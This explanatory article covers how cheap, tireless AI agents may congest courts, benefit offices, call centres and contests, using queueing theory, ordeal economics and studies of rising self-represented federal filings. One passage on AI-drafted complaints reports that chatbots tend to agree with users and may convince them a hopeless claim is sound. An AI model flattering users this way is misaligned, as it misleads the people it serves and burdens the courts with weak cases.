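# Congestion from AI agents in courts, public services, call centres and markets

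## Why do tireless agents strain institutions built for people?

An AI agent is a language-model system that takes steps towards a user's goal, such as drafting a letter, placing a call or filing a form. Agents make it much easier to ask an institution for a benefit, a refund, a court hearing or a copy of a document. Staff, judges or counterparties still have to answer, and their number does not grow with the number of requests. When there are more requests than they can handle, everyone who depends on the service waits longer or gets a worse answer.

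Households in England and Wales pay council tax, a local property tax, according to their home's valuation band, and can appeal to the Valuation Office Agency if they think the band is too high. In *Flood warning*, an article in Computer Weekly, Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, describes asking an AI agent called OpenClaw whether his band was fair compared with his neighbours'. It immediately reported that his was higher than all of theirs and proposed next steps. He stopped it there, but writes that it would otherwise have looked up the neighbours' floor areas in energy-certificate data, measured their extensions from Ordnance Survey maps, downloaded past sale prices, and written and sent the appeal. This would take a person an evening, probably more. Loosemore estimates that it would have cost him "one click and about 12p". He might have lost the appeal, but he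 would have spent almost nothing on it, and someone at the agency would still have had to deal with it.

While that official reads one appeal, the others wait. Their wait is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who acts. The delay or loss of quality that one more request causes for everyone else using the same limited service is called a congestion externality. Its size depends on how close the service already is to full capacity.

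*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains a service. A surge that staff absorb easily does not count, nor does one caused by a change in the law. The paper's definition of an agent is broad enough to include ordinary consumer chatbots, since most can now search the web.

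AI agents can flood an institution quantitatively, by sending more requests, or qualitatively, by making each request longer or more complex. For example, an agent might apply for benefits its user had never heard of, or turn a one-page complaint into thirty pages of legal argument that officials must read. The distinction matters when choosing remedies, because a cap of one appeal per household per year doesn't limit the length of the appeal. Both kinds of flooding can happen at once, for instance when officials receive many long submissions that are also wrong because a model invented the legal authorities they cite.

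### How friction rations a service

Friction is the time, effort, skill or money that a request takes, and it limits how many requests people make. In the simplest model, a person applies when the chance of success times the value of success exceeds the friction, measured in money. Suppose an appeal has a one-in-five chance of saving a homeowner £200, so it is worth £40 on average. A homeowner who would pay £60 to keep the evening free won't appeal. If appealing cost only 12p, a one-in-a-thousand chance of success would be enough, since a thousandth of £200 is 20p.

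Few people calculate like this, and Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that stigma and other psychological frictions shape what individuals do. They still think the model often describes whole populations well, and they cite Boston, where an app for requesting municipal services led to 33% more reports.

Public bodies often plan, without saying so, for the effort of applying to keep some people away. TNO's *When AI floods government services* (2026), from the Dutch applied-research organisation, observes that governments design services for fewer users than are entitled to them. Schmitz and colleagues note that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up rates. Some of this effort is accidental, but governments also impose it deliberately. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, followed the rules of Medicaid, the American health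 programme for people on low incomes, through three governorships in Wisconsin. The effort demanded of applicants rose and fell with each governor's political philosophy. Such changes can pass as technical fixes, which makes them attractive to politicians who would rather not argue in public about who should get what.

### Three burdens, and what an agent does to each

Moynihan and colleagues divide the burdens people face when dealing with the state into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Schmitz and colleagues use these categories and match each type of cost to the agent abilities that could reduce it.

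| Burden | What it asks of the person | Agent abilities that reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning costs | Finding out that a programme exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply | Explaining rules in plain language; checking the user's data against eligibility rules; watching for unclaimed entitlements |
| Compliance costs | Completing forms and renewals, supplying documents, answering officials' further demands | Writing to fit the case; operating websites; finding and attaching files; tracking deadlines |
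| Psychological costs | Bearing stigma, loss of autonomy and the stress of the process | Remembering the case so that the user need not explain it again; checking progress; handling rejections and follow-up calls |

The mapping describes what agents could do and is not based on measurements of how far each burden has fallen. The case that agents could reduce learning costs is strong. In surveys that Moynihan and colleagues cite, 43% of the people eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American tax credit for low-paid workers, did not know that it existed. Reminder letters from the tax authority raised take-up by 41% among people who had at first not claimed. Software that checks a user's entitlements every month can presumably raise take-up more than a letter can.

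Psychological burdens look harder to remove. In a survey of Americans who were probably eligible for food stamps but did not receive them, 27% said they would not apply. Many disliked the idea of depending on the government, or did not want others to see them paying with food stamps. An agent can spare its user a humiliating phone call, but it can do little about the embarrassment of using food stamps at a checkout.

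### Ordeals as a screen

Economists have long defended friction, but AI agents undermine the mechanism this defence relies on. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) start from the fact that officials cannot observe need directly. They define an ordeal as a burden that a person must bear to qualify for a transfer, one that uses up the applicant's time or comfort and benefits nobody. Eyal and Herlitz give long waits, travel and form-filling in health care as examples.

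Suppose a transfer would raise one person's wellbeing by 100 units and another's by only 10. If applying for it is an ordeal that lowers wellbeing by 11 units, the first person still ends up 89 units ahead, but the second ends up one unit behind. Only the first person applies, so the office has sorted the two without examining either.

Nichols and Zeckhauser also show how a milder restriction that hurts recipients in itself can leave them better off by allowing a larger transfer. Ordeals are the limiting case of such restrictions. In their model, a high earner pays a tax that goes to a low earner. The transfer must stay small enough that the high earner does not cut back on work and pose as poor to collect it. If the low earner can earn as much as he likes, the largest such transfer is 1.25. Limiting his earnings to 3.6, below the 4.375 he would otherwise choose, makes posing as poor less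 attractive, so the transfer can rise to 1.575. The low earner's utility then rises from 3.454 to 3.500.

An agent can stop an ordeal from screening applicants without removing it entirely. In the example with 100 and 10, lowering the burden from 11 to 9 is enough, because both people then apply. The office then has to work out for itself which of them is in need, because the queue and the form no longer screen out the other.

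*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loss in public consultations. Officials have tended to treat a coherent, well-argued comment as a sign that its writer cared and knew something about the issue. Once most people use a model to draft their comments, fluency and length no longer indicate either, even if strict identity checks confirm that a real person submitted each one. Better-behaved models would not help much, because each comment is harmless by itself and the problem comes from their combined effect.

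### Who the screen keeps out

As Nichols and Zeckhauser acknowledge, the argument for ordeals holds only if the ordeal burdens impostors substantially more than the people the programme is for. Waiting in line may meet this condition, because an hour is worth more to someone with a high wage, but a confusing form may not. Deshpande and Li (2019) prove this formally in the online appendix to *Who Is Screened Out?*. They take the standard model, make the burden of applying mental effort instead of time, and get the opposite result.

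Their main evidence comes from closures of American Social Security offices, which help people file disability claims. After a closure, applications in the surrounding area fell by 10% and the number of people receiving disability benefits fell by 16%. The larger fall in recipients shows that the extra hassle deterred people who would have qualified. If it had mostly deterred weak claims, recipients would have fallen by less than applications. The effects were largest for applicants with moderately severe conditions and for those with little education. Congestion at neighbouring offices seems to have caused much of this screening, more than longer journeys or missing information did.

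A randomised trial provides partly contrary evidence. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, studied about 30,000 people aged 60 and over in Pennsylvania who were probably eligible for food stamps but did not receive them. One group got a letter about their likely eligibility, another got the letter plus help by phone with the application, and a control group got nothing. Nine months later, 6% of the control group had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got only the letter and 18% of those who got both. As Nichols and Zeckhauser would predict, the people who enrolled because of the letters and help were less needy than the control group's enrollees. They had higher net incomes and fewer illnesses, and were more likely to speak English as their main language. But the roughly 70% who never responded to the letters looked needier than those who did.

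The two studies are compatible if the effect of friction depends on its kind and on who finds it hardest. Closing an office takes help away from people who cannot manage the forms alone, while a letter reaches people who open their post. *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation* (Herd, Hoynes and colleagues, 2023) goes further and treats burdens as both a key source and a consequence of inequality. On this evidence, friction is at best a crude way to select for need. It does hold numbers down, though, so an office that loses it has to find another way to limit them.

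### What "tireless" adds to "cheap"

Making a request takes an AI agent few resources, and repeating it gets no harder. For a person, the fifth call about the same refund is harder than the first, because patience runs out and the hour on hold could have gone to work or to the children. That lost hour is an opportunity cost, which a phone queue imposes on every human caller. Software on hold uses only a little of its user's computing time.

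Chatbots that help people write appeals bring in more cases at the first stage, but tireless agents also add cases at the later stages, which rely on people dropping out. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims, one in ten claimants appeals, all of them lose, and one in ten of the losers appeals again. The agency handles 110 appeals. If a chatbot triples the number of first appeals and the same share of losers drops out, the agency handles 330. If agents then take every losing case to the second stage, the total rises to 600, even though the same 300 people are appealing.

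*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) treats the number of agents someone can run as a source of power separate from the quality of each agent. Someone with twenty agents can wait in twenty phone queues at once instead of one, or send the same request to twenty offices and keep the best answer.

Most evidence so far concerns people using AI to write with less effort, rather than agents that work tirelessly. In nearly all of the 84 suspected cases of flooding that Schmitz and colleagues collected, people used a model to write text and handled the remaining steps by hand. In May 2026, TNO described agents that phone service providers with a synthetic voice as existing technology that few people had adopted. But the absence of tireless agents from the record is weak evidence that nobody is using them. Officials notice a strangely polished forty-page letter, but they can't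 distinguish an agent from a person by the trace it leaves when it fills in a short online form.

### Claims that friction had suppressed

Much of the new demand will come from people who were always entitled. In older American estimates gathered by Moynihan and colleagues, the share of eligible people who enrolled was close to 100% for universal programmes such as Social Security, but about two-thirds for food stamps, 50–70% for Medicaid and 30–60% for unemployment insurance. An agent that gets the rest enrolled is carrying out the law as the legislature wrote it, and Loosemore, despite his alarm, calls the old reliance on frustration unfair.

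Making it easier to apply doesn't have to lower the quality of applications. In the Pennsylvania trial, about 75% of applications succeeded in every group, so the extra ones were as sound as the rest. But the helpers there were trained staff who checked each caller's likely eligibility before filing, and an agent that can file for 12p has much less reason to do that.

It is also unclear who will benefit from agents. Sharp and colleagues suggest that affluent people could use premium agents to get better outcomes from health and legal systems, or that publicly provided agents could claim entitlements for people who now miss out because of the paperwork. Even the second, better outcome would strain a service with a fixed staff, because a valid claim takes at least as long to process as a hopeless one and the office then has to pay it.

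## When does one more request harm everyone else?

One more call to an office delays other callers very little when the office is quiet, but on a busy morning it can add several hours to their combined waiting time. The simplest model in queueing theory shows how steeply this delay rises. Calls arrive at random, on average λ (lambda) an hour. One clerk can handle an average of μ (mu) calls an hour, though calls vary in length. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the average caller spends 1/(μ−λ) hours on the line, including the wait and the call itself.

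If the clerk can handle ten calls an hour and gets eight, the office has spare capacity, but the average caller still spends half an hour on the line for a six-minute call. This happens because calls bunch together and the clerk can't use earlier idle time to serve later callers. At nine calls an hour, the average rises to an hour.

We can work out how much time an extra call takes from other callers by adding up everyone's time. If λ callers an hour each spend 1/(μ−λ) hours on the line, together they spend λ/(μ−λ) hours for every hour the office is open. When λ goes up slightly, this total rises by μ/(μ−λ)² hours per extra call. The extra caller spends 1/(μ−λ) hours, and the remaining λ/(μ−λ)² hours fall on other people. This remainder is the congestion externality.

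| Calls per hour (the clerk can handle 10) | Time the caller spends | Delay to everyone else, added together |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| 9 | 1 hour | 9 hours |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 38 hours |

Hassin and Haviv explain where these hours come from in *To Queue or Not to Queue*, a survey of how customers behave in queues. Suppose a caller always lets everyone else go first, even breaking off mid-call when somebody new rings. This caller delays nobody and, when eight calls come in an hour, spends two and a half hours on the line. Changing the order of service doesn't change the total time that callers spend, so the same caller in an ordinary queue still adds two and a half hours to the total, but spends only half an hour on the line, and the other two hours fall on other people.

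Longer requests delay everyone else, just as additional requests do. If the eight calls take seven minutes on average instead of six, the average time on the line goes from 30 minutes to 105. Delays also grow when call lengths vary more, even if the average length stays the same. If 19 callers in 20 need three minutes and the twentieth needs 63, the average call still takes six minutes, but the average wait before the clerk picks up grows from 24 minutes to 69. This could happen to an office if most people write a paragraph and a few send forty pages of AI-drafted argument.

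### Why people call too much, and what a toll would do

Many call centres tell callers nothing about the length of the queue, according to *Optimal Queue Design* (2023). Suppose people know only the average time on the line. Each answered call is worth $20 to the caller, an hour on the line costs the caller $20, and plenty of people would like to call. Calling is worthwhile while the average is under an hour, so more people call until it reaches an hour, which happens at nine calls an hour. The clerk then provides $180 worth of answers an hour, but callers spend nine hours of their time, also worth $180, getting them, so they gain nothing overall.

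Fewer calls would be better, because the net benefit per hour, 20λ − 20λ/(10−λ), is highest when (10−λ)² = 10, or at about 6.84 calls an hour. Callers then spend 19 minutes on the line, at a cost of $6.32 each, and the service yields about $93.50 an hour after waiting costs. A toll of $13.68 per call would reduce calls to this rate, because the toll and the $6.32 add up to the $20 that a call is worth. The toll also equals the cost of the delay that each caller causes other people. Economists call this a corrective toll or Pigouvian charge.

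The whole $93.50 is toll revenue. With or without the toll, the callers are no better off than if they had stayed at home, so they gain from the toll only if the office spends the money on something they value, such as a second clerk.

Naor (1969), in *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*, worked out this kind of toll for queues that customers can see before they join. Edelson and Hildebrand (1975), in *Congestion Tolls for Poisson Queuing Processes*, did the same for queues they can't see, and the example above is a case of their model. If ten people an hour think about calling and each can see how many are ahead, they will join until there are ten on the line, and the service yields about $82 an hour, compared with nothing when they can't see the queue. Capping the queue at four or charging a $12 toll would raise that to $120.

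Naor also warned against letting an agency that wants revenue set the toll. In this example, such an agency would charge $16, and the yield would fall to about $113. When callers can't see the queue and are all alike, the toll that raises the most money is also the best one for society. Edelson and Hildebrand showed that when people value their time differently, the most profitable toll can be too high or too low.

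*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) applies a non-monetary toll to several AI agents that share one human supervisor. Each question carries a penalty for the attention it uses, which leads agents to ask less and search for answers themselves when the supervisor is busy. For small sets of tasks, this method came within a fraction of a percent of optimal, and its advantage over a policy that ignores congestion grew with the number of tasks. But one organisation owns all of those agents and can make them apply the penalty, whereas a tax office can't impose one on the agents that contact it.

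### When the caller no longer minds waiting

If every caller has an agent that holds the line, an hour's wait costs $1 instead of $20. Calling then remains worthwhile until the wait reaches 20 hours, which happens at 9.95 calls an hour. No phone line keeps people on hold for 20 hours, but a backlog of emails or online forms can grow in the same way. Anyone still calling without an agent would have to spend $400 worth of time to get a $20 answer, so they would give up.

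The agents' users don't gain either. The clerk now provides $199 worth of answers an hour, but the waiting also costs $199 in total, because the longer queue cancels the saving from cheaper waiting. With the right toll, cheaper waiting would be a real improvement, and a service that only agents used would yield about $173 an hour, far more than the $93.50 that people could get from it.

The change could also be hard to spot while it is happening, because a call centre that watched only its average wait would miss it. If agents make four of the nine calls an hour, people calling in person make the other five, and the average wait stays at one hour. Each further call by an agent displaces one by a person. The average wait starts to rise only when agents alone make more than nine calls an hour, and by then nobody is calling in person.

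The $20 an hour combines the opportunity cost of holding the line with the cost of a late decision. An agent removes the first but not the second. For a routine query, $1 an hour may be a fair guess at the remaining cost. For a tenant whose housing benefit has stopped, lateness may be most of the cost, since arrears build up at the same rate whether the tenant or an agent is on the phone.

Lecture notes from Clemson University (2005) set out a model of waiting lists, by the economists Lindsay and Feigenbaum, in which joining takes a fixed amount of effort and the service loses value with every week of delay. Suppose a service is worth $100 today and loses 2% of its value a week. If joining takes $30 worth of effort, people keep joining until the list is about 60 weeks long, because the service will be worth $30 to them by the time they get it. If an AI agent reduces that effort to $1 worth,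 the list grows to well over four years, and the staff work as hard as before to deliver a service worth only $1 to each person who receives it.

### Who should go first

An office that can't change how many people call can still change the order in which it answers them. Under the cμ rule, the clerk first serves the caller with the highest c × μ, where c is what an hour's delay costs that caller and μ is how many calls of that kind the clerk can finish in an hour. Suppose two callers each need six minutes, and one loses $20 per hour of delay while the other loses $1. Serving the $20 caller first costs the other caller 10 cents, while the reverse order costs the $20 caller $2. Among callers with the same c, the shortest calls go first because they delay the next caller least.

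This is a reason to give agents a slower lane, if the office can tell them from people. Suppose people make five calls an hour and agents make four. If the clerk answers calls in order of arrival, everyone spends an hour on the line, which costs $104 in total for each hour the office is open. If people always go first, they spend 12 minutes on the line, agents spend two hours, and the total cost falls to $28. Each agent's user is about a dollar worse off.

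The argument's weak point is its assumption that agents' users lose little from delay. That may be true of someone whose agent is shopping around for a refund. But someone whose agent is calling about stopped housing benefit loses money or sleep every day, and may be using an agent because they couldn't manage the call. A slower queue for all agents would treat both users the same.

Sorting mistakes also matter. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) corrects the cμ rule for cases where software has to guess the type of each request. The corrected rule gives each label the average cost of the requests that actually carry it. If one in ten callers labelled as agents is really a person losing $20 an hour, and the rest are agents losing $1 an hour, the average for that label is $2.90 an hour, almost three times what it would be without the errors.

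Delaying an appeal may do no harm until the deadline passes and a great deal afterwards. *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (2025) points out that a rule based on the current harm from delay will give such a case priority only once it is already late. *On Learning the cμ Rule in Single and Parallel Server Networks* (2018) proves that where staff differ in what they can do, a fixed cμ order can let queues grow without limit even though the staff have enough capacity.

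The ranking can reverse when callers hang up. *The cμ/θ Rule for Many-Server Queues with Abandonment* (Atar, Giat and Shimkin, 2010) shows that an overloaded service keeps waiting costs lowest by ranking callers on cμ/θ, where θ is the rate at which they give up. Suppose people lose $20 for each hour they wait (c = 20) and hang up after half an hour on average (θ = 2), while agents lose $1 an hour (c = 1) and hold for 20 hours (θ = 0.05). If a clerk can handle 10 calls an hour from either group (μ = 10), people score 100 and agents 200. Agents rank higher because people who aren't served soon hang up and stop adding to the total, whereas agents stay in the queue and accumulate. To put people first, an office would have to count a person's abandoned call as a separate loss, larger than an agent's.

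Prices could separate people from agents without anyone having to check who is calling. In the example with five people and four agents, the fast lane saves 1.8 hours, which is worth $36 to a person and $1.80 to an agent's user, so any fee between those amounts will separate them. Selling priority can backfire, though, if callers are all alike. With eight calls an hour and a waiting cost of $20 an hour, each caller is better off buying priority at any price up to $8, whatever the others do. Hassin and Haviv note that all of them then pay and nobody gets through any faster.

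It is also unclear whether people like such trades. *A Market for Time* (2003) reports a field experiment in which randomly chosen customers in a queue were offered up to $10 to let a stranger cut in. Most agreed, and higher offers made them more likely to agree, but only a small minority took the money.

### When extra requests are a loss

In the examples so far, an answered call is worth $20 to the caller and nothing to anyone else. Real requests vary widely in how they affect other people. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems*, by mySociety, a British charity that builds websites for dealing with public bodies, divides them into requests with a private benefit, those with a collective benefit, and zero-sum interactions, where one side's success is the other's failure.

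A claim for a state benefit mostly helps the claimant. One more claim is a loss only if it is worth less than the staff time it takes plus the delay it causes. At eight calls an hour, that delay came to two hours, or $40. A claim that keeps a family housed is easily worth more than the staff time and delay, but a speculative appeal that wins its sender a few dollars on average is not. The size of the payment is a poor guide to what a claim is worth, because the taxpayer loses what the claimant gains. But where the law already grants people the money, a rise in valid claims is better seen as a reason to hire staff than as a harm to prevent.

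Mass claiming predates AI agents. Schmitz and colleagues point to claims management companies, which have long filed templated claims for delayed flights and personal injuries in return for a share of the payout. An AI agent can file the same kinds of claims without taking a share.

Grants and jobs also bring a private benefit, but applicants compete for a fixed number of them. An extra application lowers everyone else's chances and gives reviewers more to read, and the public gains only if the new proposal is better than the one it displaces. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) mentions a dramatic surge in research-grant proposals, which people have linked to AI reducing the effort required to almost nothing. The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, chooses partly at random among applications that score above a cutoff. This removes the reward for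 polishing an application that already clears the cutoff.

Some requests help people who never made them. When somebody reports a pothole, every driver on that road benefits. mySociety's site WhatDoTheyKnow publishes freedom-of-information requests and their replies, so the next person who wants the same document can read it there. If a published answer prevents two later requests, the original request has saved the office more work than it created.

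Queueing theory also covers cases where one more user helps the others. Hassin and Haviv describe a seven-seat shuttle that leaves only when full, so each new passenger shortens the wait for the rest. Passengers who think only of themselves may use it too little. Naor remarked that when the value of a service depends on how many people use it, the right policy is sometimes a subsidy instead of a toll.

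Published answers save work only if people check them before asking, and the thousandth report of the same pothole gives the council no new information. Agents could reduce these duplicate requests or add to them. An agent can search an archive more thoroughly than most people would, but its user has little reason to make it search first if a new request takes no money or effort.

In a planning dispute, the neighbour who objects succeeds only if the applicant fails. mySociety thinks such systems need the biggest reform, because both sides have an incentive to keep sending more submissions. It sees a warning sign wherever officials use the number of submissions to measure how strongly people feel. AI makes that number a poor guide, just as it makes good writing a poor guide in public consultations.

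### Writing more and ending up in the same place

Corchón's *The theory of contests* surveys models of this kind of fight and gives litigation as one example. In the basic version, two sides compete for a prize worth V, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If a unit of effort costs c, each side ends up using V/(4c) units. In a dispute over $10,000 where a page of argument costs $50 to produce, each side writes 50 pages, spends $2,500 and wins half the time.

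Then AI cuts the cost of a page to 50 cents. Each side now writes 5,000 pages, still spends $2,500 and still wins half the time. The official deciding the case gets 10,000 pages instead of 100. Both sides would be better off tossing a coin, which would give them the same chance of winning for free. But neither can safely go without AI, because a side paying $50 a page against an opponent paying 50 cents will win about 1% of the time.

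The result changes if the sides were unequal to begin with. Suppose each page filed in a dispute costs the landlord $50, but costs the tenant, who has no lawyer and must learn the law from scratch, $450 in time and effort. The landlord writes 18 pages and the tenant two, so each spends $900, and the tenant wins one time in ten. If an agent cuts the tenant's cost to $50 a page, the tenant wins one time in two, but each side now spends $2,500 and the file grows from 20 pages to 100. Whether this is a gain depends on how often the tenant was in the right, which the model leaves out.

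The basic model also lets volume decide the outcome, which a good judge wouldn't allow. Corchón discusses a more general version in which the effect of effort can vary. If writing twice as much improves a side's odds by only 15%, each side in the $10,000 dispute spends $500 instead of $2,500. Both sides therefore write less when volume has less influence on the decision-maker. However, total spending rises with the number of rivals. In the basic model, two contestants together spend half the value of the prize, and ten spend 90% of it.

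*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes an earlier, similar problem in discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Searchable digital files could have made discovery cheaper, but there were now far more documents to request. Lawyers could run up the other side's costs by demanding too much or by hiding important pages among irrelevant ones. Large American companies reported that their average spending on major litigation rose from $66 million each in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. A trade association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties handed over more than a thousand pages for every page shown at trial.

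These figures come from companies and lawyers who had an interest in making discovery look wasteful, and Curl and colleagues accept that the evidence can't establish what digitisation caused. They also recognise that some of the extra work may help courts reach the right answer, and that the argument doesn't apply to work without an opponent, such as planning an estate. Where there is an opponent, they expect AI to increase the legal work needed to get the same result. Judges would then take longer to decide or hand more of the work to their assistants.

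## Are AI-written filings overloading the courts?

American federal courts record whether each side in a civil case had a lawyer, which makes them the best place to look for an effect of AI on caseloads. For most of the past two decades, self-represented litigants ("pro se" litigants in American usage) accounted for about 11% of federal civil cases. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that their share reached 16.8% in the fiscal year ending in September 2025.

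The study covers more than 4.5 million cases from 2005 onwards, excluding prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation. It matches them to 46 million docket entries, the items in a court's log of each case, such as motions, responses and orders. It also uses an AI-text detector to check 200 complaints (the documents that start a lawsuit) from each year between 2019 and 2026.

| Year | Self-represented cases | Share of civil cases | Sampled complaints with signs of AI text |
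|---|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT | 23,210 a year | about 11% | 0.1% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | – | – | 18.0% |

Cases with lawyers grew much less than self-represented cases, which are still a small minority but accounted for 59% of the growth in civil filings over the earlier average. The case figures are for fiscal years and the text figures are for calendar years.

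*The New Pro Se* (2026), by Or Cohen-Sasson of the University of Miami, covers 2.8 million filings and gives nearly the same result. The plaintiff had no lawyer in 11.3% of cases before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and in 16.9% afterwards. That share grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before the release and by three points a year after it. The rise was gradual, with no clear jump at the release, as one would expect if people took up a new tool over time. The share reached 22.3% in the last quarter of the data.

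This happened even though filing a federal case costs $405, about twice the median fee in state courts. Judges can waive advance payment for people who can't afford it, but the share of self-represented cases with such a waiver fell from 42% to 36%. Given the rise in filings, this implies that self-represented cases without a waiver grew by roughly 70%. The fee was probably not the main obstacle for many people. A federal complaint has to explain why the court has jurisdiction and allege enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss. This is hard to do without legal training, and a chatbot makes it much easier.

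### New plaintiffs, or old ones without lawyers?

Almost all the growth in people representing themselves is among plaintiffs. Shah and Levy counted 39,167 cases in 2025 in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer, up from an average of 19,705 before ChatGPT. Cases in which only the defendant lacked one fell from 4,650 to 3,896.

Some of these plaintiffs might have hired a lawyer in the past. Suppose a lawyer charges $10,000, and the better result and saved effort are worth $10,500 to the client. If a chatbot makes filing without a lawyer $1,000 more attractive, the lawyer is now worth only $9,500, less than the fee, so the client files alone. This raises the self-represented share without adding a case. Other people would once have stayed out of court because neither option was worthwhile, and each of them adds a case. Since the number of cases with lawyers did not fall, Shah and Levy think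 these newcomers may explain the growth, but they can't rule out that new clients replaced those who stopped using lawyers.

Shah and Levy's model also predicts that self-representation should grow most in kinds of case where many people already did without lawyers, since many others were presumably close to doing so. To test this, they split 86 kinds of case into two groups by their self-represented share before ChatGPT. The "simple" group includes civil rights cases (51%) and foreclosures (31%), and the "complex" group includes patent cases (3%). After ChatGPT, the share rose sharply in the simple group and barely moved in the complex one.

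Vermont is an extreme case. Its federal court used to get about 45 self-represented cases a year but got 1,121 in fiscal year 2024. Nearly all the new plaintiffs wanted the court to order the immigration agency to decide their applications, some of which had been pending for two years or more. They shared instructions online, including a widely read guide that described having Microsoft's Copilot draft the petition and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to polish it. Their grievances were real, but the agency's backlog created work for the court, and an order to decide one application may do little more than move it ahead of the others. Excluding Vermont lowers the national share by less than half a percentage point, and all but six states had more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year before ChatGPT.

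### More work, but no visible delay

It is hard to tell whether recent cases take longer than old ones because many recent cases haven't finished. Suppose half of all cases take six months and half take 18. Cases that began years ago would have lasted 12 months on average. Among cases that began nine months ago, only the six-month ones would have ended, so averaging the finished cases would make courts appear twice as fast as before.

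To avoid this, Shah and Levy looked only at the first 180 days of each case and dropped any case that began less than 180 days before their data ended in December 2025. Every remaining case therefore had the same time to produce motions or end. A 180-day window misses whatever happens later, but a longer one would exclude more of the newest cases, where an effect of AI should be easiest to see.

In the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases produced 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than they had on average before ChatGPT. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, so the number of cases per court must have risen by about 87%. Entries per case began to rise only in 2025. Averaged over the period since late 2022, total entries were up by 64%.

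These figures measure activity and only loosely track judges' working hours, because a two-line scheduling order and a forty-page motion each count as one entry. Entries also rose in cases with lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5 per case, which suggests that lawyers are producing more documents too. This does not show the arms race that Shah and Levy worry about, in which both sides write more and neither gains an advantage, because the cases with lawyers are separate from the self-represented ones.

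Despite the extra activity, the share of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days stayed within its pre-pandemic range. Cases with lawyers didn't slow down noticeably either, and the results were similar for windows of 90 days and a year. This is surprising if the courts were close to full capacity, because total civil filings in 2025 were 14% above their old average. In the earlier example of a clerk who can handle ten calls an hour, a 14% increase from eight calls an hour would raise the average time on the line from 30 minutes to about 70.

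Federal courts may have had more spare capacity than their reputation suggests. Judges and their staff may also be working longer hours or giving each case less attention, which would lower quality without affecting measures of case duration. So the evidence supports a rise in workload, but does not yet show that the extra work delays other cases.

### Are the new cases weaker?

Shah and Levy found little sign that easier drafting has brought in weaker claims. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed 63% after ChatGPT's release, compared with 60% before. The share that settled rose from 20% to 23%, outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, and wins stayed below 1%. Because there were so many more cases, the number of settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, which means many more people are getting something from the other side even though the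 odds are roughly unchanged.

Cohen-Sasson got a less encouraging result by comparing complaints that looked AI-written with others from the same period, in civil rights cases and a broad group of claims under other federal statutes. The AI-looking complaints contained 37% more legal citations per thousand words, yet judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. Also, 48% of them ended before the defendant had answered, compared with 39% of the rest. Plaintiffs who filed AI-looking complaints won less often, but only 47 of their cases reached a judgment with a clear winner. They won about three of those, which is far too few to support a conclusion.

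Cohen-Sasson offers several explanations. Federal judges ask whether the alleged facts make a claim plausible, but chatbots are better at adding citations than at finding facts. Easier drafting may also attract people with weak claims. And because chatbots tend to agree with their users, they may convince someone that a hopeless claim is sound. He can't distinguish between these explanations with his data.

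Part of the gap may come from timing. The comparison covers only finished cases, and AI-looking complaints became more common towards the end of the period. A case from mid-2025 that has already finished must have finished quickly, and many quick endings are dismissals. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges the general problem of unfinished cases, and a fixed window like the one Shah and Levy used would help show how much it affects this comparison.

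The two studies are compatible. About 18% of the finished complaints in the comparison looked AI-written. If these are 7.5 percentage points more likely to be dismissed, they raise the overall dismissal rate by only about 1.3 points, which would be hard to notice in national figures.

### How many filings did AI write?

Shah and Levy used a commercial detector called Pangram, which flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. With 200 complaints a year, the margin of error around the 18% figure runs from roughly 13% to 24%. The sample also includes lawyers' complaints. Self-represented people are under-represented because the sample comes from a public archive to which mainly lawyers, journalists and researchers upload documents.

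Cohen-Sasson scored 12,842 complaints from people without lawyers on three features of AI prose, instead of using a commercial detector: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote like this before chatbots existed, so he subtracted the share of older complaints that passed the same threshold. This left 13.9% of recent complaints in free prose and 4.3% of those on the courts' standard forms, which have less room for text that could show AI use. As a check, he shows that the flagged share rose almost in step with the number of ChatGPT users, but this is weak support because any two quantities that rise steadily will be closely correlated.

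State courts handle more than 90% of American civil cases. *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, published in November 2026 by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes a study of complaints in four state courts. It reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, as AI-written, depending on its settings. Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and a lot of boilerplate, which gives detectors fewer clues, and companies may not have trained their detectors on it.

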